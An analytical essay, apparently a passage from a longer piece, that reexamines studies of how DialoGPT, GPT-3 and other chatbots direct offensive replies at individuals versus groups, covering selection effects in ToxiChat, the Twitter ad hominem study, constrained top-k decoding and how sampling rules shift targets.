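| Offensive human comments | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| of these, group-directed | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Group-directed share | 50% | 75% | 73% |

Suppose a model perfectly imitates the people in the random half, so that half of its offensive replies attack groups. Compared with the pooled human figure, the model would seem to have shifted by 23 percentage points from attacking groups to attacking individuals, but the whole difference would be a selection effect.

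Whether flagged comments attack groups more often depends on the classifier, which was trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) introduced that corpus to study biased implications in language. Its labels distinguish posts that imply something about a social group from plain insults to an individual, but they also record whether a post could offend anyone. A classifier trained on that general question wouldn't necessarily flag attacks on groups more often. But given its purpose, the corpus probably contains many such attacks, and the classifier may have given higher probabilities to the kind of post it saw most often. Since the researchers kept only comments with a probability of at least 0.7, any such difference would affect which comments they included. Baheti and colleagues don't report how the targets differ between the halves, so the effect could be large,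 negligible or in the opposite direction.

The selection seems to have greatly affected how offensive people looked. In ToxiChat, Reddit users were more offensive than either model. The result was different in the later test on threads ending in an offensive comment. For that test, the Reddit users' replies came from a separate set of 500 threads, and the paper mentions no requirement that those replies be offensive.

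| Replies to offensive comments | Reddit users | DialoGPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 29.8% | 29.6% | 41.0% |
| Containing listed profanity | 16.6% | 5.6% | 26.6% |
| Agreeing with the comment | 21.0% | 13.8% | 18.6% |
| Average length, presumably in words | 12.84 | 9.02 | 23.62 |

By these percentages, DialoGPT is about as offensive as the Reddit users, and GPT-3 is clearly more offensive. The percentages are rough because they come from classifiers, and the offensiveness classifier did worse on the models' replies in ToxiChat than on messages in general, with an F1 score of 0.673 for GPT-3 and 0.489 for DialoGPT. But human raters found a similar rate for DialoGPT, 26.0%. Both models had seemed to give offence less often than people, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the human comments.

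The selection of threads could also explain the difference in targets, and the random half of the released corpus could settle whether it does. If the models still attack individuals more than human commenters do when the flagged half is left out, selection isn't the whole explanation. If the gap disappears, selection probably explains all of it. The test requires no new labels, only a record of which half each thread belongs to. The example that Ecosyste.ms reproduces has fields for text, targets, stance and plausibility, but none for the half or the community, so a researcher might have to ask for the original list or reconstruct it.

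The result for DialoGPT would be imprecise because the sample is small. The model is more offensive when it answers an offensive comment, so the random half probably contains fewer than half of its 179 offensive replies. If that half contained 60, and 30 of them attacked individuals, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The result for GPT-3 would be more precise because it has more offensive replies in total.

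The invented example may also overstate the effect. In the flagged half, the models were replying to offensive comments. If many of those comments attacked groups, a model that copied people well would often continue the attack, and its own group-directed share would rise above 50% in that half. The size of the rise depends partly on how often its replies agree with the comments, because a reply that endorses an attack on religious people has the same target, while one that objects is more likely to attack the person who made it.

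### Different positions in the thread

The human comments and the models' replies also respond to different kinds of message. Of the 2,623 human comments, 2,000 respond to a post (one in each thread) and 623 respond to another comment. All 4,000 model replies respond to a comment.

This could easily affect the targets. Most people who respond to Sam's post about Mill Road will probably talk about cars, cyclists or the council. Once someone has written "Cyclists are selfish, every last one", the next person has an individual to argue with. If people make more personal attacks at that point, a model that imitated them perfectly would still seem to attack individuals too often, because the human replies used for comparison are mainly responses to posts.

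The models also had less context than people, who could read a thread's title and post before commenting. The models received only comments, and in 1,377 threads they received just one. Suppose a post complains about landlords and the only comment is "They're all crooks." A person who has read the post can add another insult about landlords. The comment alone doesn't identify who "they" are, but a model's reply can use "you" and fit well enough whatever the topic. In the thread about libertarians, neither model received the question that started the discussion.

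No one seems to have measured how much either difference matters. Both affect DialoGPT and GPT-3 alike, and a better comparison would remove them. A researcher could take threads from the random half, remove the last human comment and have the model write a reply in its place, with the title and post included. The person and the model would then answer the same message with the same information. Running this with and without the post would show how much the missing context contributed. This would be easy with DialoGPT, which Microsoft released publicly, though the model might handle posts badly if it had learned only from comments.

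### DialoGPT's filtered training data

One explanation applies mainly to DialoGPT, whose training data had been filtered for offensive phrases. The filter clearly affected its vocabulary. Baheti and colleagues searched the offensive replies in ToxiChat for 378 swear words, slurs and similar expressions, and found at least one in 3.35% of DialoGPT's replies (6 of 179), 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. Using a classifier to select the human comments probably raised the Reddit figure, because classifiers recognise swearing easily. In the later test, GPT-3's replies contained profanity more often than the Reddit users' did.

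Zhang and colleagues applied the phrase filter to the reply in each training example, but not to the message it answered. An exchange where someone answered a foul comment with "So true" could stay in the data unless it came from a community they had excluded. DialoGPT could learn from such exchanges to agree with offensive comments while seeing few offensive words in the replies. This would explain why it still tended to agree with them but hardly ever swore.

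The filter may also have removed a larger share of attacks on groups than of personal ones, and excluding offensive communities would have added to this effect by removing places where people routinely attack the same group. The rule against bland replies may have had the opposite effect. It deleted, among others, replies in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times, and these might have included some stock insults, such as "You have no idea what you're talking about". Their removal would push DialoGPT away from personal attacks, but only slightly, since such bland replies made up only about 1% of the data.

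DialoGPT's filter can't explain GPT-3's shift, because it did not apply to the very large collection of web pages GPT-3 learned from, and GPT-3's replies contain plenty of abusive vocabulary. A different gap in the training data might have had a similar effect on GPT-3, which may have had less specific material for attacking the usual targets of particular Reddit communities because the web as a whole contains less about them than Reddit does. But then the two models would have moved in the same direction for separate reasons. It is simpler to suppose that the selection of human comments, or the different positions in the thread, shifted both comparisons. The filter might still account for some additional shift in DialoGPT, but the available figures are not enough to measure it.

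Reply length is an even less promising explanation. A claim about a whole group might take more words than "You're an idiot", and DialoGPT's replies were shorter than the Reddit users' in the later test. But GPT-3's were nearly twice as long as the Reddit users'. Brevity could at most have contributed to DialoGPT's shift, and if it did, GPT-3's longer replies should have shifted its targets the other way.

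### Implausible replies and uncertain labels

Workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's to be implausible, meaning that they were ungrammatical or did not fit the conversation. A reply that does not fit the conversation is unlikely to be a pointed remark about the group being discussed, and the people who label it have to guess what it means. In the later test, DialoGPT answered a complaint about women on dating sites with a reply that began "Yep, most girls will ask to see her promos." The raters found the reply implausible but offensive, and it is hard to tell whether it targets women in general or one particular woman.

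Workers agreed less about the models' replies than about human comments. Krippendorff's alpha for offensiveness was 0.32 for the models' replies and 0.45 for human comments, and for stance it was 0.18 and 0.26. Both models' replies were harder to judge, though this was probably more true of DialoGPT, which produced twice as many implausible replies as GPT-3.

Because a reply counted as offensive if two of five workers flagged it, this disagreement could have produced false cases of offence. If each worker wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, and their mistakes were independent, 2.3% of harmless replies would get at least two flags. That would be about 42 of DialoGPT's replies, nearly a quarter of the 179 labelled offensive, and 37 of GPT-3's, about a tenth of its 389. With a 10% error rate, false cases would make up most of DialoGPT's total. The high F1 score from the check on 40 threads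 suggests that the real error rate was lower than that. But those threads contain only 40 replies by DialoGPT, and at its average rate about four of them would be offensive, too few to show how reliable the labels are for this model.

False cases would shift the targets only if workers tended to assign them to individuals. That seems plausible, because workers could choose "comment author" for almost any strange reply but would need some hint in the text to choose "Muslims" or "veterans". Anyone with the corpus can check part of this by leaving out the replies that workers found implausible. If the share of attacks on individuals then falls, especially for DialoGPT, incoherence accounts for some of the shift. Requiring three workers to agree instead of two would also be a useful check, but it would require each worker's answers, and the example record from the corpus contains only their combined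 verdict.

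## Personal attacks in replies to Twitter posts

In *Nice Try, Kiddo*, a study of Twitter replies, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) avoid two of ToxiChat's problems. They collected 14,585 pairs of a post and a human reply, then had DialoGPT answer the same posts. They also counted only attacks on the post's author, excluding those on celebrities and other third parties. But they report these attacks as a share of all replies, not of offensive replies.

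The posts date from August to October 2020 and cover four topics, which the researchers identified by hashtag. #BlackLivesMatter (4,037 pairs) and #MeToo, the movement against sexual violence (2,859), concern marginalised groups. Veganism (3,697) is controversial but doesn't concern a marginalised group. Working from home, or #WFH (3,992), is mostly uncontroversial.

### What counted as an attack

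An ad hominem attacks a person instead of the person's position. Crowd workers looked for five kinds: condescension and accusations of stupidity, ignorance, bias, and trolling or lying. They put everything else under "other". Even mild remarks qualified, such as answering a misspelt post with "You mean 'you're'", which attacks its author for ignorance. Many of these attacks would probably not have counted as offensive in ToxiChat.

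An insult aimed at a group also counts as a personal attack, but only if the group includes the post's author. In the researchers' example, "those who promote veganism are arrogant fools" is a personal attack in reply to a post that says everyone should be vegan, but not in reply to one whose author claims not to understand veganism.

Attacks are fairly rare, so the researchers didn't label a random sample. In the first round, workers labelled 300 replies for each topic and each source (people or DialoGPT). Half of each 300 contained a phrase such as "you are" or "your", which the researchers had found to be more common in attacks. In two later rounds, the researchers used a classifier to find more attacks. For the topics with few attacks, they also attached known attacks to new posts and kept those that most workers still considered attacks.

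They used these labels to train a final classifier, which then labelled all the replies. It scored an F1 of 80.0 (out of 100) on 320 test replies, half of them attacks. This score can't be used to correct the rates below, because ordinary harmless replies must be much easier to label than those in the test set. If the classifier had wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless replies, it would have found attacks in at least a fifth of the human replies about working from home, but it found them in 1.9%.

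### How often people and DialoGPT attack the author

| | #BlackLivesMatter | #MeToo | #Vegan | #WFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, by classifier | 20.8% | 19.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DialoGPT, by classifier | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| DialoGPT, by hand (100 random replies per topic) | 16% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

According to the classifier, DialoGPT's replies attack the post's author about as often as people's replies do on the first two topics, and more often on the other two. Weighted by the number of posts, the overall rate is 14.6% for DialoGPT and 11.2% for people.

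Personal attacks by people and by DialoGPT follow the same order across topics, but the differences between topics are smaller for DialoGPT. People attack a post's author 11 times as often under #BlackLivesMatter as under #WFH, while DialoGPT does so three times as often. DialoGPT probably didn't learn this order from discussions of the same movements. #MeToo only became widespread in October 2017, the last year of DialoGPT's training data. The model more likely learned to answer heated posts with heated replies.

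The hand-labelled replies cast doubt on how much more often DialoGPT makes personal attacks than people do. Workers found 31 attacks in 400 DialoGPT replies, while the classifier's rates would predict about 59, a difference too large to be due to chance. DialoGPT still attacks more often overall if the classifier overcounts people's attacks just as much, but less often than people if it overcounts only DialoGPT's. Hand-labelling a random sample of human replies would show which is true, but the researchers don't report doing so.

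In the first round, workers labeled both human and DialoGPT replies by hand, and one reply could have several labels. On #BlackLivesMatter and #MeToo, they gave 178 attack labels to human replies and 92 to DialoGPT's. On the other two topics, they gave 20 to human replies and 43 to DialoGPT's. This supports the finding that DialoGPT attacks authors too often on calm topics, and suggests that it may do so too rarely on heated ones.

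However, the first round doesn't measure how often attacks naturally occur, because the researchers made half the sample replies with a "you" phrase. Suppose 30% of replies with such a phrase are attacks, as are 5% of the others. Then 17.5% of an evenly split sample would be attacks, whether people or DialoGPT wrote the replies. But a writer who naturally uses these phrases in 20% of replies would attack in 10% of all replies, and one who uses them in 40% would attack in 15%. To estimate the natural rates, one would need to know how often people and DialoGPT each use these phrases.

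The classifier may also be biased in how it treats "you", since it learned mostly from replies chosen this way. A good F1 score doesn't rule that out, because Yue and Vance proved that a labeller can agree closely with human labels overall and still produce a badly wrong trend.

### Which kinds of attack

The first-round labels also show what kinds of attack people and DialoGPT made.

| Kind of attack | People | DialoGPT |
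|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 62 (31%) | 46 (34%) |
| Condescension | 35 (18%) | 10 (7%) |
| Other | 33 (17%) | 44 (33%) |
| Trolling or lying | 26 (13%) | 22 (16%) |
| Bias | 25 (13%) | 5 (4%) |
| Stupidity | 17 (9%) | 8 (6%) |

Sheng and colleagues describe the human attacks as mostly condescension and ignorance, and DialoGPT's as mostly ignorance and "other". Ignorance is the most common category in both. Condescension and accusations of bias make up smaller shares of DialoGPT's attacks than of the human ones, and "other" makes up twice as large a share.

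Topic can't explain all of this shift. People's attacks come overwhelmingly from the two heated topics, where accusations of racism or sexism are most likely to come up, but the shift also appears within #BlackLivesMatter alone. There, "other" makes up 14% of the labels for people's attacks and 32% for DialoGPT's, while condescension makes up 21% for people's and 7% for DialoGPT's.

"Other" covers vulgar insults, name-calling, accusations of bad logic and vaguer put-downs such as "You're better than this." Workers may also have used it for replies that were hostile but hard to interpret. They agreed slightly less about DialoGPT's replies than about people's, and the researchers suspect this is because human replies are longer and more coherent. So the shift could partly be due to DialoGPT's replies being less clear. A condescending reply has to sound superior about something in particular,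 which is difficult for a model that only loosely follows the post.

### Further training on each topic

The researchers then made four copies of DialoGPT and trained each one further on the human replies to a single topic. Each copy learned from roughly 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and then answered all the posts. The classifier found these attack rates:

| Further training on | #BlackLivesMatter | #MeToo | #Vegan | #WFH |
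|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| #BlackLivesMatter | 27.5% | 24.6% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
| #MeToo | 27.3% | 25.5% | 12.1% | 6.2% |
| #Vegan | 19.1% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| #WFH | 11.0% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Training on the calmer topics lowered the rate of personal attacks on every topic, including those the copy hadn't trained on. Training on the heated topics raised the rate on both of them but hardly changed it on the calm ones. These copies seem to have learned when to attack as well as how often.

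The experiment also tests whether DialoGPT produced more personal attacks than people on calm topics because it was trained on Reddit but compared with people on Twitter. After the model was trained on the Twitter replies about working from home, 1.9% of its replies on that topic attacked the tweet's author, the same rate as in people's replies. On veganism, the same kind of training reduced the rate from 12.0% to 6.3%, close to the human rate of 4.7%. The mismatch between Reddit and Twitter data could therefore explain much of the original excess.

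They can't explain the results on the heated topics. The copy trained on #BlackLivesMatter replies attacked authors in 27.5% of its replies on that topic, compared with 20.8% of people's replies. For the #MeToo copy, the figures were 25.5% and 19.1%. Either these copies exaggerated a pattern in their new training data, or the classifier flags generated text too readily. It's hard to say which, because the researchers didn't label these two copies' replies by hand.

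The available hand labels weaken the case for a large effect. In 400 random replies by the #WFH copy, workers found 24 attacks, compared with 31 for the original model. That difference could easily be chance, whereas the classifier's rates imply a fall from 59 to 26. Training on replies about working from home also changes much more than the number of attacks, because those replies are friendlier and cover different subjects. A cleaner test would be to train one copy on all the #BlackLivesMatter replies and another on the same replies without the attacks.

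In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text they added, up to a fifth of the training data, the more toxic the models' output became. They measured toxicity in general, so their results don't show whether the additional abuse would target the person being addressed.

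### Changing the choice of words

The second intervention changes the decoding without altering the trained model. It modifies top-k sampling, which draws each token from the *k* most probable ones, to discourage phrases that resemble known attacks.

It needs two lists of phrases, one typical of attacks and one typical of other replies. The researchers counted every sequence of three, four or five words in the labelled replies and gave each a salience score. For attacks, the score of a phrase *u* is

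$$S(u) = \frac{\text{count}(u \text{ in attacks}) + 0.5}{\text{count}(u \text{ in other replies}) + 0.5}$$

A phrase that occurs five times in attacks and never elsewhere scores (5 + 0.5) / (0 + 0.5) = 11, which is the score of "you're a troll". Adding 0.5 prevents division by zero and lowers the scores of very rare phrases. A phrase needs a score of at least 5.5 to get on the list, so one that never occurs elsewhere needs three uses in attacks (a score of 7), since two give a score of only 5. If the phrase also occurs once in a harmless reply, it needs eight uses in attacks. The list of harmless phrases is made the same way with the counts swapped, and includes "thank you for" and "you are right".

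The program then writes a reply one token at a time:

1. It keeps the model's 40 most probable next tokens and draws ten candidates from them.
2. It accepts the first candidate without a check if the reply has fewer than five tokens so far.
3. After that, it joins a candidate to the four tokens before it. The model represents every token as a list of numbers, and the program averages the five lists into one.
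4. It computes how similar this average is to each phrase on the attack list, which it has averaged in the same way, and takes the mean. It does the same for the harmless list.
5. It accepts the candidate if the similarity to attacks is no greater than the similarity to harmless phrases. Otherwise it tries the next one.
6. If all ten candidates fail, it deletes the previous token and tries again from there. After going back five times, it stops checking, so that it can't get stuck.

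Suppose a reply so far reads "I honestly think you're a", and each word is one token. Adding "troll" produces a mean similarity of 0.60 to attacks and 0.52 to harmless phrases, so the program rejects it. It accepts "genius", which produces 0.51 and 0.55. (These numbers are invented.) Because the program compares whole phrases, it can still use "troll" in a sentence about Norwegian folklore. But it never checks replies that end within five tokens, which probably include "You're a troll".

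For comparison, the researchers tried two existing methods. One puts a nonsense phrase, found by automatic search, in front of each post. The other, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates each reply.

| Version of DialoGPT | #BlackLivesMatter | #MeToo | #Vegan | #WFH | Attacks in 400 replies, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
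| Original | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 31 |
| Nonsense phrase | 12.6% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 22 |
| PPLM | 11.1% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 8 |
| Trained on #WFH | 11.0% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 24 |
| Constrained top-k | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 9 |
| Trained on #WFH and constrained | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 12 |

The constraint cuts the overall rate of personal attacks from 14.6% to 4.3% as measured by the classifier, and the hand labels also show a large fall. But PPLM did equally well by the hand labels, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that the constraint is the most effective single method. They also don't show any benefit from combining the constraint with further training.

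The constraint barely harms the replies. Workers rated 25 replies per topic from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the post. Average coherence was 4.3 for the original and 4.4 with the constraint. The paper reports that average relevance rose from 3.1 to 4.1, but the four topic scores for the constrained version average only 3.3. PPLM's replies were less coherent, at 3.8, and no more relevant. The #WFH copy's replies were more relevant (3.6) but somewhat less coherent (4.0).

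This experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than the further training does, because the model's weights and training data stay the same. Attack rates in generated text therefore can't be attributed to the training data without considering the decoding. However, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary top-k sampling caused DialoGPT's original excess of attacks, because the researchers designed the constraint to suppress attacks and gave it labelled examples of them.

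### Attacks on groups, and other models

The study doesn't count attacks on groups that don't include the author. This matters especially for the constraint, whose attack list comes from replies that attack authors and is full of phrases containing "you". When the program rejects such a phrase, the model might write something harmless instead. In one of the paper's examples, "This is so true" replaces a complaint about the author's "victim complex". But the model could also insult vegans or protesters in general, and the reported rate would still fall. Sheng and colleagues released their data and code, so another team could check this by labeling the replies for attacks on third parties and groups.

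Other models attack their users at different rates. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave three chatbots messages likely to provoke unsafe replies and used classifiers to judge the replies. Across several sizes of each model, DialoGPT implicitly offended the user in 17 to 19% of replies, Plato-2 in about 9% and Blender in 4.5 to 9%. They also measured biased opinions about gender, race and religion, but used a different set of messages, so the two rates can't be combined to show what share of attacks targeted users rather than groups.

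Unlike DialoGPT on calm topics, newer assistants may make fewer personal attacks than people do. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, took 97 attacks on a candidate's character from US presidential debates and compared the candidates' responses with those of five models. The candidates attacked their opponent's character in return 32% of the time. When the models had no particular candidate to imitate, they did so 15% of the time on average, ranging from 3% for GPT 4.1 mini to 24% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers attribute the gap to safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't test versions of the models without it. The candidates were also trying to win an election, which gave them a reason to hit back that a model prompted as a generic debater doesn't have.

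## How the rule for choosing words changes who gets mentioned

Sheng and colleagues designed a constrained top-k rule to avoid phrases typical of personal attacks, and it reduced such attacks by DialoGPT without any change to the model. Ordinary decoding rules only favour probable words over improbable ones, but that could still affect who gets attacked, because "you" is one of the most common words in conversation and most names of groups are rare.

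### From full sampling to beam search

The simplest rule, full sampling, draws each token at random with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Most other rules change the probabilities first. Temperature, written τ here, raises each one to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/\tau}}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x* given the text so far. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already most probable, and near 0 the rule becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

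Top-k and nucleus sampling keep a set *V* of the most probable tokens and make all the others impossible:

$$p_V(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) \big/ \sum_{x' \in V} p(x') & \text{if } x \in V \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In top-k sampling, *V* always has *k* tokens. In nucleus sampling, it has only as many as are needed to reach the threshold, so it may contain one token at one point in a sentence and hundreds at the next.

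Beam search is a deterministic, approximate way to find the single most probable reply *T* to a conversation *S*. With a width of 16, the program extends 16 partial replies by every possible next token, keeps the 16 results with the highest total probability, and repeats until the replies are complete.

An invented example shows how far these rules can differ. A model is about to write the first word of a hostile reply to a thread that mentions no group. "You" has a probability of 0.15. Twenty group names, such as "Vegans" and "Landlords", have 0.005 each, or 0.10 together. Sixty other words share the remaining 0.75 equally.

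| Rule | Opens with "You" | Opens with any of the group names |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 15% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 35% | 5% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 16% | 5% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 17% | 0% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 24% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the nucleus contains only "You" and the sixty other words, whose probabilities add up to 0.90, so no group name can be chosen. The probability of "You" rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.9, or about 0.167, and the combined probability of the groups falls from 0.10 to zero.

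Nearly all of this shift comes from the loss of the groups. A cut at 0.9 can raise a token's probability by at most 11% (a factor of 1/0.9), so openings with "You" barely become more frequent overall, even though their share of the openings that name a target rises from 60% to 100%. The gain can be larger over a whole reply, because every token of a stock insult may be kept. A five-token reply could become up to 69% more likely.

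Nucleus sampling can exclude ordinary words. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". A threshold of 0.95 leaves "is" as the only possible next word, which excludes "was".

### When the thread already names a group

The result changes if somebody in the thread has just complained about cyclists. Suppose "Cyclists" has a probability of 0.08 and the other nineteen group names share 0.02, with "You" still at 0.15. A nucleus cut at 0.9 drops the other nineteen names but keeps "Cyclists" and raises it to about 0.089. The cut therefore only slightly reduces the share of openings that name a group, from 10% to about 9%, and all of those openings are now about cyclists.

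Many ToxiChat threads probably name a group, but the models never received the title or the post. If the group's name appeared only there, it would still have been an improbable word.

An attack on a group can also use common words such as "they" and "these people", which most cuts would leave in. "Women" is probably common enough too, so a cut that removed the names of rarer groups could have left the insults to women in ToxiChat, though nobody seems to have checked this.

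### Human text compared with text from each rule

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how much the rule matters in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the opening lines of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, and compared the results with what people had written.

The first measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/12, its perplexity would be 12, so low values mean predictable text. Self-BLEU measures how many short phrases a passage shares with the other passages, and higher values mean less variety. The last column gives the percentage of passages that ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

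| Source of text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% |
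| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than anything people write. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Full sampling produced text that was too unpredictable and sometimes nonsensical, such as a passage about whales that included a made-up creature called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling produced text with perplexity closest to that of human writing.

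The researchers also tried a test that combines the model's probabilities with people's ratings of how typical a text seems. A high score means that a classifier can't use the two to tell human text from generated text. Top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored nearly 0, although people liked their output, because both rules give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, including words that people regularly use. To get usable scores, the researchers mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in, and nucleus sampling then scored highest, at 0.97.

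Newer measurements suggest that the lower nucleus threshold in ToxiChat, 0.9, reduces variety somewhat. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. One of their measures is the average number of words a text runs before fewer than 72% of them are distinct. It was 94.6 for human texts, 121.4 for full sampling, 83.7 for a nucleus threshold of 0.95, 69.8 for a threshold of 0.9, and 38.5 for a temperature of 0.7.

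None of this text was abusive, and no one labelled targets in it. The measurements show that common settings reduce the variety of words, but a model could use fewer different words and still insult the same people.

### Why the likeliest replies are generic

In conversation, beam search tends to overuse stock phrases. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained an early dialogue model on film subtitles. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies, although "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences.

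The explanation is partly arithmetic. If 5% of people answer "What is your name?" with "I don't know", and the other 95% give one of a thousand equally common names, each name has a probability of less than 0.1%. The most probable answer is therefore "I don't know", even though almost everyone gave a name. The same could happen with targets. If attacks on twenty groups are together more common than "You're an idiot", but each is rarer, a rule that picks the most probable reply will output "You're an idiot" every time.

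As a remedy, Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the other person said:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T} \left\{ \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T) \right\}$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that in a thread about cyclists, "You're an idiot" has a probability of 0.002 and "Cyclists never stop at red lights" has a probability of 0.0005. Across all threads, their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. With no penalty, the rule selects the personal insult. With λ at 0.5, the insult scores −2.76 and the remark about cyclists scores −1.84, so the rule selects the remark.

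The full penalty led to ungrammatical replies, so the researchers applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. A second version generated a long list of candidates by beam search and re-ranked them by how well each reply predicted the message it answered. On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words from 0.107 to 0.270, and human judges preferred the results to the original model's.

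More specific replies aren't necessarily less personal. The original model's top answers to "What are you doing?" included "Get out of here", and the re-ranked answers included "I told you to shut up", both aimed at the addressee. Whether re-ranking would bring back attacks on groups probably depends on how closely those attacks are tied to the thread's subject.

Generic replies do not fully explain ToxiChat's findings. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable words, so it would produce attacks on many different groups if their names were among those words. The generic-reply explanation applies more directly to Blender's beam search.

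### Rare sentences that a model learns badly

Rare attacks can disappear before decoding as well as during it, because the model might already assign them too little probability. This error is hard to measure in English, since nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around the problem with an artificial language. They trained one model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned, which gave them the exact probability of every sentence in it. They then trained further models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence, the error was the difference between two log probabilities:

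$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

*L* is the artificial language and *M* is the model that learned from it, so a negative error means the model underestimates the sentence's probability.

The models underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. With repeated training, a GPT-2 model learned the probabilities of the sentences it had seen almost perfectly, but it still made errors on new ones. More training data reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off, and even 30 million sentences did not remove it.

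LeBrun and colleagues scrambled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words, and found that the probability that rare sentences had lost had gone to garbled text like this, not to common sentences. A model with only this fault would make fewer attacks on unusual groups and produce more gibberish, while its stock insults stayed about as frequent as before. The fault therefore doesn't explain the shift towards stock insults without the effect of decoding.

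The result also helps make sense of the Holtzman study, where full sampling slightly overused rare words. A model can overuse rare words and still produce too few rare but sensible sentences, if many of the rare words turn up in the wrong places.

The effects of learning errors and decoding might therefore add up. Suppose people open 10% of hostile replies with a group name, while a model gives these names 8% and nonsense the other 2%. Full sampling would produce fewer group openings than people do, with "You" still at 15%. A nucleus cut would then remove the nonsense, along with any group names that fell below the threshold, and part of their probability would go to "You". There is a good reason for the cut, since Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every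 remaining token is possible in the language. But the proof does not guarantee that the discarded tokens were all mistakes.

Most of the models that learned the artificial language were of the same type as the model that produced it, and the language is probably simpler than English. The size of the error for real insults is unknown.

### How decoding changes what models write about groups

The closest evidence on demographic groups comes from Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They prompted GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model, with openings such as "The gay person was known for" and collected 100 completions per opening at each decoding setting. They then used classifiers to detect negative sentiment and low regard for the group.

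As *k* varied from 10 to 2,000, the share of GPT-2's completions with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people and from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians. More varied text was also more negative. In some comparisons, the settings changed which group received more negative text. With GPT-2, the order of Christians and Muslims depended on whether the nucleus threshold was above or below about 0.65. With GPT-Neo, the order of Black and white people switched at a *k* of about 250.

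Settings that made word choice more random tended to narrow the gap between groups, but only because text about the better-treated group became negative faster. As the temperature rose, the share of GPT-2's completions showing negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men.

Each opening already named the group, so these experiments tested what the models wrote about a given group, not which group a model would bring up by itself. They resemble the thread about cyclists more than the thread that mentions no group. Still, they suggest a second way decoding might change whom a model targets. If a nucleus cut makes remarks about some groups milder, fewer of those remarks will count as attacks, even if the model mentions the groups just as often.

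More recent figures are smaller. *Position* (2026) compared two decoding settings on text about Christian and Muslim men and women. The looser setting changed the rate of stereotyped keywords by −0.2 to +2.3 percentage points, depending on the group.

More random decoding doesn't always produce more names, either. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that news articles by GPT-4o contained fewer named people, places and organisations at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.7 or below. At high temperatures, many irrelevant words become more likely, and together they may displace names that would fit. The number of names mentioned could therefore rise and then fall as randomness increases.

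### Narrow output in newer models

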